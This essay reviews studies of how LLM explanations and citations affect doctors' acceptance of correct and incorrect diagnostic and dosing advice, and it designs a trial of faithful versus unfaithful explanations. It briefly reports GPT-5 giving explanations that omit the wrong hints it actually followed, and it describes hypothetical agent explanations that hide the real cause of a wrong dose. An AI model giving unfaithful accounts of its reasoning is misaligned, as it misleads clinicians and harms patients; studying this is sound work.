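A doctor who judged the agent's advice perfectly would score 100% on both adoption and resistance. A doctor who always follows the agent scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. If an explanation raises one rate and lowers the other by a similar amount, it has changed how willing doctors are to follow the agent without making them better at judging its advice.

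### Step-by-step reasoning against a list of diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats in a randomized experiment. Each of 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without support. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis.

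Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without support (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also right 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Neither of those groups did significantly better than radiologists without support. All three supported groups found the advice about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

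The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first one on its list.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

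The list did badly, as radiologists who saw it gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis repeated the model's errors 25% or 31% of the time, and those who also saw the full reasoning did so 30% of the time. Compared with the plain diagnosis alone, the reasoning does not appear to have helped them reject wrong diagnoses.

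The error figures are also weak evidence about the formats themselves. GPT-4 got four of the 20 cases wrong when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a plain diagnosis and seven when it wrote a list, so the groups saw different mistakes, and some may have been easier to believe than others. The two reliance rates can't be calculated either, because nobody recorded each radiologist's diagnosis before they saw the model's, and a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed the model.

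The gain in accuracy has a similar problem, because GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format and 75% in the plain one. That one extra correct case could add up to 5 points to the radiologists' accuracy, most of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% without support. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, so the second check could easily have missed a real difference. The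 researchers also note that this check excludes the cases in which the format mattered most.

The first two columns give the most useful comparison for judging explanations. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% if the explanation was wrong. This may be reasonable, since a radiologist who recognizes the disease on the scan should name it whatever the explanation says. But if false statements in an explanation made so little difference, an influence that the explanation never mentions is even less likely to make a reader cautious.

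### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, an agent that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it judges the evidence insufficient, and answers with citations. In their study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The study recorded the physician's first answer to each question before showing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The physician then marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

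With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Overall, they adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a physician who accepted every answer would have scored higher than the physicians did on average.

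The two rates changed sharply with the physicians' opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supporting | No citation judged supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA disagreed with physicians and they found a supporting citation, they gave up their own answer in 77% of cases where CORA was right and 65% of cases where it was wrong. Without a supporting citation, they did so in 34% and 8% of cases, respectively. Physicians who found a citation therefore followed CORA's advice much more often, but hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

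The physicians reasonably took a supporting citation as a sign that the answer was correct. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The danger is in the wrong answers that physicians still judged to be supported. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues think their physicians often failed to notice when that fact was missing.

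An outdated guideline can fully support a wrong answer, so the researchers also go too far in claiming that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. The physicians had little chance to notice an outdated source, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook to keep reputation from affecting the ratings. A display used in clinical care should show each source's name and date.

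The study did not randomize perceived support. Each physician rated the passages after committing to her own answer and seeing CORA's, so a physician already inclined to adopt CORA's answer may have rated its passages more favorably. In that case, the change of mind would explain the rating, not the reverse. Wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have come from harder questions, where physicians were less confident. The design therefore cannot establish the abstract's claim that perceived support "increased" adoption, although the discussion describes the harmful effect as observational and imprecise.

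The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, and no group that reconsidered the question without CORA. Some of the rise in accuracy could therefore have come from the answer alone or from reconsidering the question.

### When support does more good than harm

Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that the citations did cause these differences. Support would then raise adoption of correct advice by 42.9 percentage points and lower resistance to incorrect advice by 57.2. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with the doctor. Let p be that share, counting only disagreements in which one of the two is right. Support helps if

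42.9p > 57.2(1 − p)

p > 57.2 / (42.9 + 57.2) = 0.57

At these rates, a citation that looks supportive improves decisions only if the agent is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. The table applies the rates to 100 disagreements.

| Disagreements in which the agent is right | Right final answers with support | Right final answers without support |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73 | 40 |
| 78 | 68 | 47 |
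| 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 40 | 52 | 69 |

CORA was right in 171 of 219 such disagreements (78%), well above the break-even point. That point is uncertain because it depends on so few decisions. Its rough 95% interval is 44% to 70%, and would be wider if it accounted for several decisions coming from the same physician.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to p, the share of disagreements in which the agent is right. Suppose an agent is right for 90% of patients, a doctor is right for 70%, and their errors are independent. The agent is right and the doctor wrong for 27% of patients, and the reverse is true for 7%, so the agent is right in 79% of their disagreements. If the same agent is used by a specialist who is right for 95% of patients, it is right and she is wrong for 4.5%, while the reverse is true for 9.5%, so the agent is right in only 32% of their disagreements. If she responded to citations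 as the physicians in the study did, she would end up with the right answer in about 48 of 100 disagreements with citations and 73 without them. Specialists may well be harder to persuade, but a hospital should measure how they respond to citations before giving them the same display as other doctors.

The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If a hospital gives errors that the agent introduces twice the weight of errors that it fails to correct, the break-even rises to 73%.

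A system can pass the threshold even if its citations are poor. When an agent is right in 78% of its disagreements with doctors, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, including a citation to an irrelevant page. A vendor who reports only a rise in accuracy has not shown that the explanations help doctors judge the advice.

### Studies that measured trust or opinion

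Several recent studies have relevant-sounding titles but did not observe clinicians making decisions. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to compare OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and GPT-4o on 315 cases with images. The physicians preferred the reasoning trace of o3 with tools in 84.1% of cases. They also ranked the answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and placed that version's answer first in 48.9% of cases. Yan, Fang and colleagues call this ranking "behavioral trust", but the physicians didn't diagnose the patients or revise a diagnosis.

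The preferred version was right in only 34.9% of cases, as judged by another language model. Yan and colleagues report over-reliance in 23.9% of that version's errors, meaning that physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers first. But physicians had to rank all three answers, so one came first even when all were wrong. A physician who would have rejected all three could still be counted as over-reliant. The opposite measure, "AI aversion", has the same defect, because it counts ranking a correct answer second as unjustified distrust even when the answer ranked first was also correct.

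In 119 of the 265 cases in which physicians preferred the trace with tools, their main reason for trusting it was that it cited literature or guidelines. Such citations were also associated with false reliance on CORA.

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied opinion on a larger scale. For each of nine cases, 37 physicians scored and ranked analyses written by six language models and by physicians of varying seniority. A measure of perceived capability derived from the scores rose with the models' results on medical benchmarks, but by smaller amounts as those results got higher. The evaluators saw reference answers beside each analysis, so their scores don't show whether they would have caught a mistake without those answers. In the pilot phase, ratings for sound reasoning correlated at 0.76 with ratings for a correct diagnosis. Physicians may partly judge the reasoning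 by whether it reaches the right answer, which they couldn't do when they don't know the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum. The raters did not know which model had written which answer. The physicians rated GPT-5 highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models favorably and saw little difference between them. They found GPT-5's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when the physicians rated them more accurate.

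The groups were small and most of the physicians were residents, but the pattern is plausible because patients who can't tell a better medical answer from a worse one will judge answers by how easily they read. The physicians saw only the text, so their ratings can't measure faithfulness, although the paper describes them that way. GPT-5 was the physicians' favorite, but its explanations almost never mentioned the wrong hints that it followed in 74% of the exam questions. The ratings and the hint test used different questions, so they can't establish whether the most highly rated explanations were also less faithful.

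*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) is a randomized evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text with each answer. Previews make checking quicker, but a preview of a passage on the right topic could produce the false reliance that Chanda and colleagues describe.

### Whether anyone has varied faithfulness

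None of these studies varied the faithfulness of an explanation while keeping the recommendation the same. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format but did not control which errors GPT-4 made. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians for their opinion of the citations CORA produced, without altering them.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, whose suggestions were either free of errors or contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians trained in AI literacy, but it didn't test the effect of explaining where the advice came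 from.

As a further step, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing correct and incorrect answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, and including answers with no citation. This would show whether apparent support causes physicians to follow the advice. However, it would still not test faithfulness, because it would vary how well the citations support the answers but not whether the answers depend on them.

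Besides neglect, one reason for the gap is that a doctor sees only the agent's text. She will respond the same way to two agents that print the same trace, even if one applies the apixaban label and the other copies an old order, so a trial comparing the two would find no effect. Faithfulness can affect her decision only when a true account and a false account of the same recommendation are worded differently. This difference matters most when something has gone wrong, such as when the agent copied the dose and one explanation reveals this while the other restates the label's dosing.

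### A trial of faithful explanations

A suitable trial would therefore keep the recommendation the same and vary the explanation of where it came from. Doctors would each read a chart, enter an initial dose, view the material assigned to their group, and then enter a final dose.

| Group | What the doctor sees before her final answer |
|---|---|
| Second look | The chart again, with no advice |
| Dose only | The agent's dose |
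| Faithful explanation | The same dose, with what actually produced it |
| Unfaithful explanation | The same dose, with a fluent argument that leaves out what produced it |

The first group measures how much doctors improve just by reconsidering, which the CORA study could not separate from the effect of the advice. The second group shows whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

Some of the recommendations would be wrong, for reasons the researchers know because they planted them. The table gives four examples for apixaban.

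| What went wrong | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied an old order | "Continues the 5 mg dose ordered in 2023" | "5 mg is the standard dose to prevent stroke in atrial fibrillation" |
| It used an outdated weight | "5 mg, based on a weight of 64 kg measured two years ago" | "5 mg, because creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL" |
| It missed ketoconazole | "5 mg, from age, weight and creatinine. Medication list not opened" | "5 mg, with no reason to reduce the dose" |
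| It used the atrial fibrillation rule for a leg clot | "2.5 mg, under the rule for atrial fibrillation" | "2.5 mg, because of age and low weight" |

The agent may ignore a planted cause, so before using a case, the researchers should replay it to confirm that the old order changes the dose. They could avoid most of this work by feeding a chosen wrong value to a coded rule, because the cause of the dose would then be certain.

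The two explanations in each pair should have the same length, tone and number of links, so that doctors don't just respond to the better-looking one. But the researchers shouldn't edit them to be equally convincing. A faithful account of a bad reason ought to convince fewer people, and editing out that difference would also remove the effect the trial is meant to detect.

The trial should also pair correct recommendations with both kinds of explanation. Suppose the agent copies a 2.5 mg dose from an old order, and the dose happens to be right. A doctor who reads "continues the dose ordered in 2023" may distrust the recommendation and switch to a wrong dose. Faithful explanations could therefore lead doctors to reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice, so the trial's main outcomes should be how often doctors accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice,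 reported separately.

The number of planted errors is a compromise. If half the recommendations are wrong, doctors will become more suspicious than they would be on a ward, but if very few are wrong, the trial will provide little data on resistance. Chanda and colleagues got only 48 relevant cases from 736 decisions. If a doctor sees 20 dosing cases for several drugs, four with a wrong recommendation, and starts out right 70% of the time, about three of the doctor's decisions will measure resistance. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance from 50% to 70% requires about 90 such decisions per group. Allowing for some similarity between one doctor's decisions, that means roughly 40 doctors in each group, or 160 in all. Detecting a smaller rise would require many more doctors.

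Final accuracy should be a secondary outcome, with errors weighted by the harm they could do. The software should also record how long each doctor spends on a case and whether she opens the chart entry behind the faulty value. If resistance rises only among doctors who open the entry, the explanation probably worked by prompting them to check. Researchers can also ask doctors about trust, mainly to see whether it rises or falls as the two rates rise.

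If the faithful explanations raise resistance without much loss of adoption, a hospital has good reason to pay for them. If the two kinds of explanation perform alike, doctors are not using the text to catch errors, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on automatic checks, such as a warning when a patient's recorded weight is more than six months old. Developers and investigators would still need a faithful account of the agent's run.

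Asking for a first dose has a drawback, because a doctor who has already typed 2.5 mg may defend it more stubbornly than one who has not yet decided. On a ward, doctors would often see the agent's dose before choosing their own. The researchers could repeat the trial with new doctors who see the advice from the start. They could not calculate the two rates from that trial, but they could compare the share of wrong doses that each group signs.
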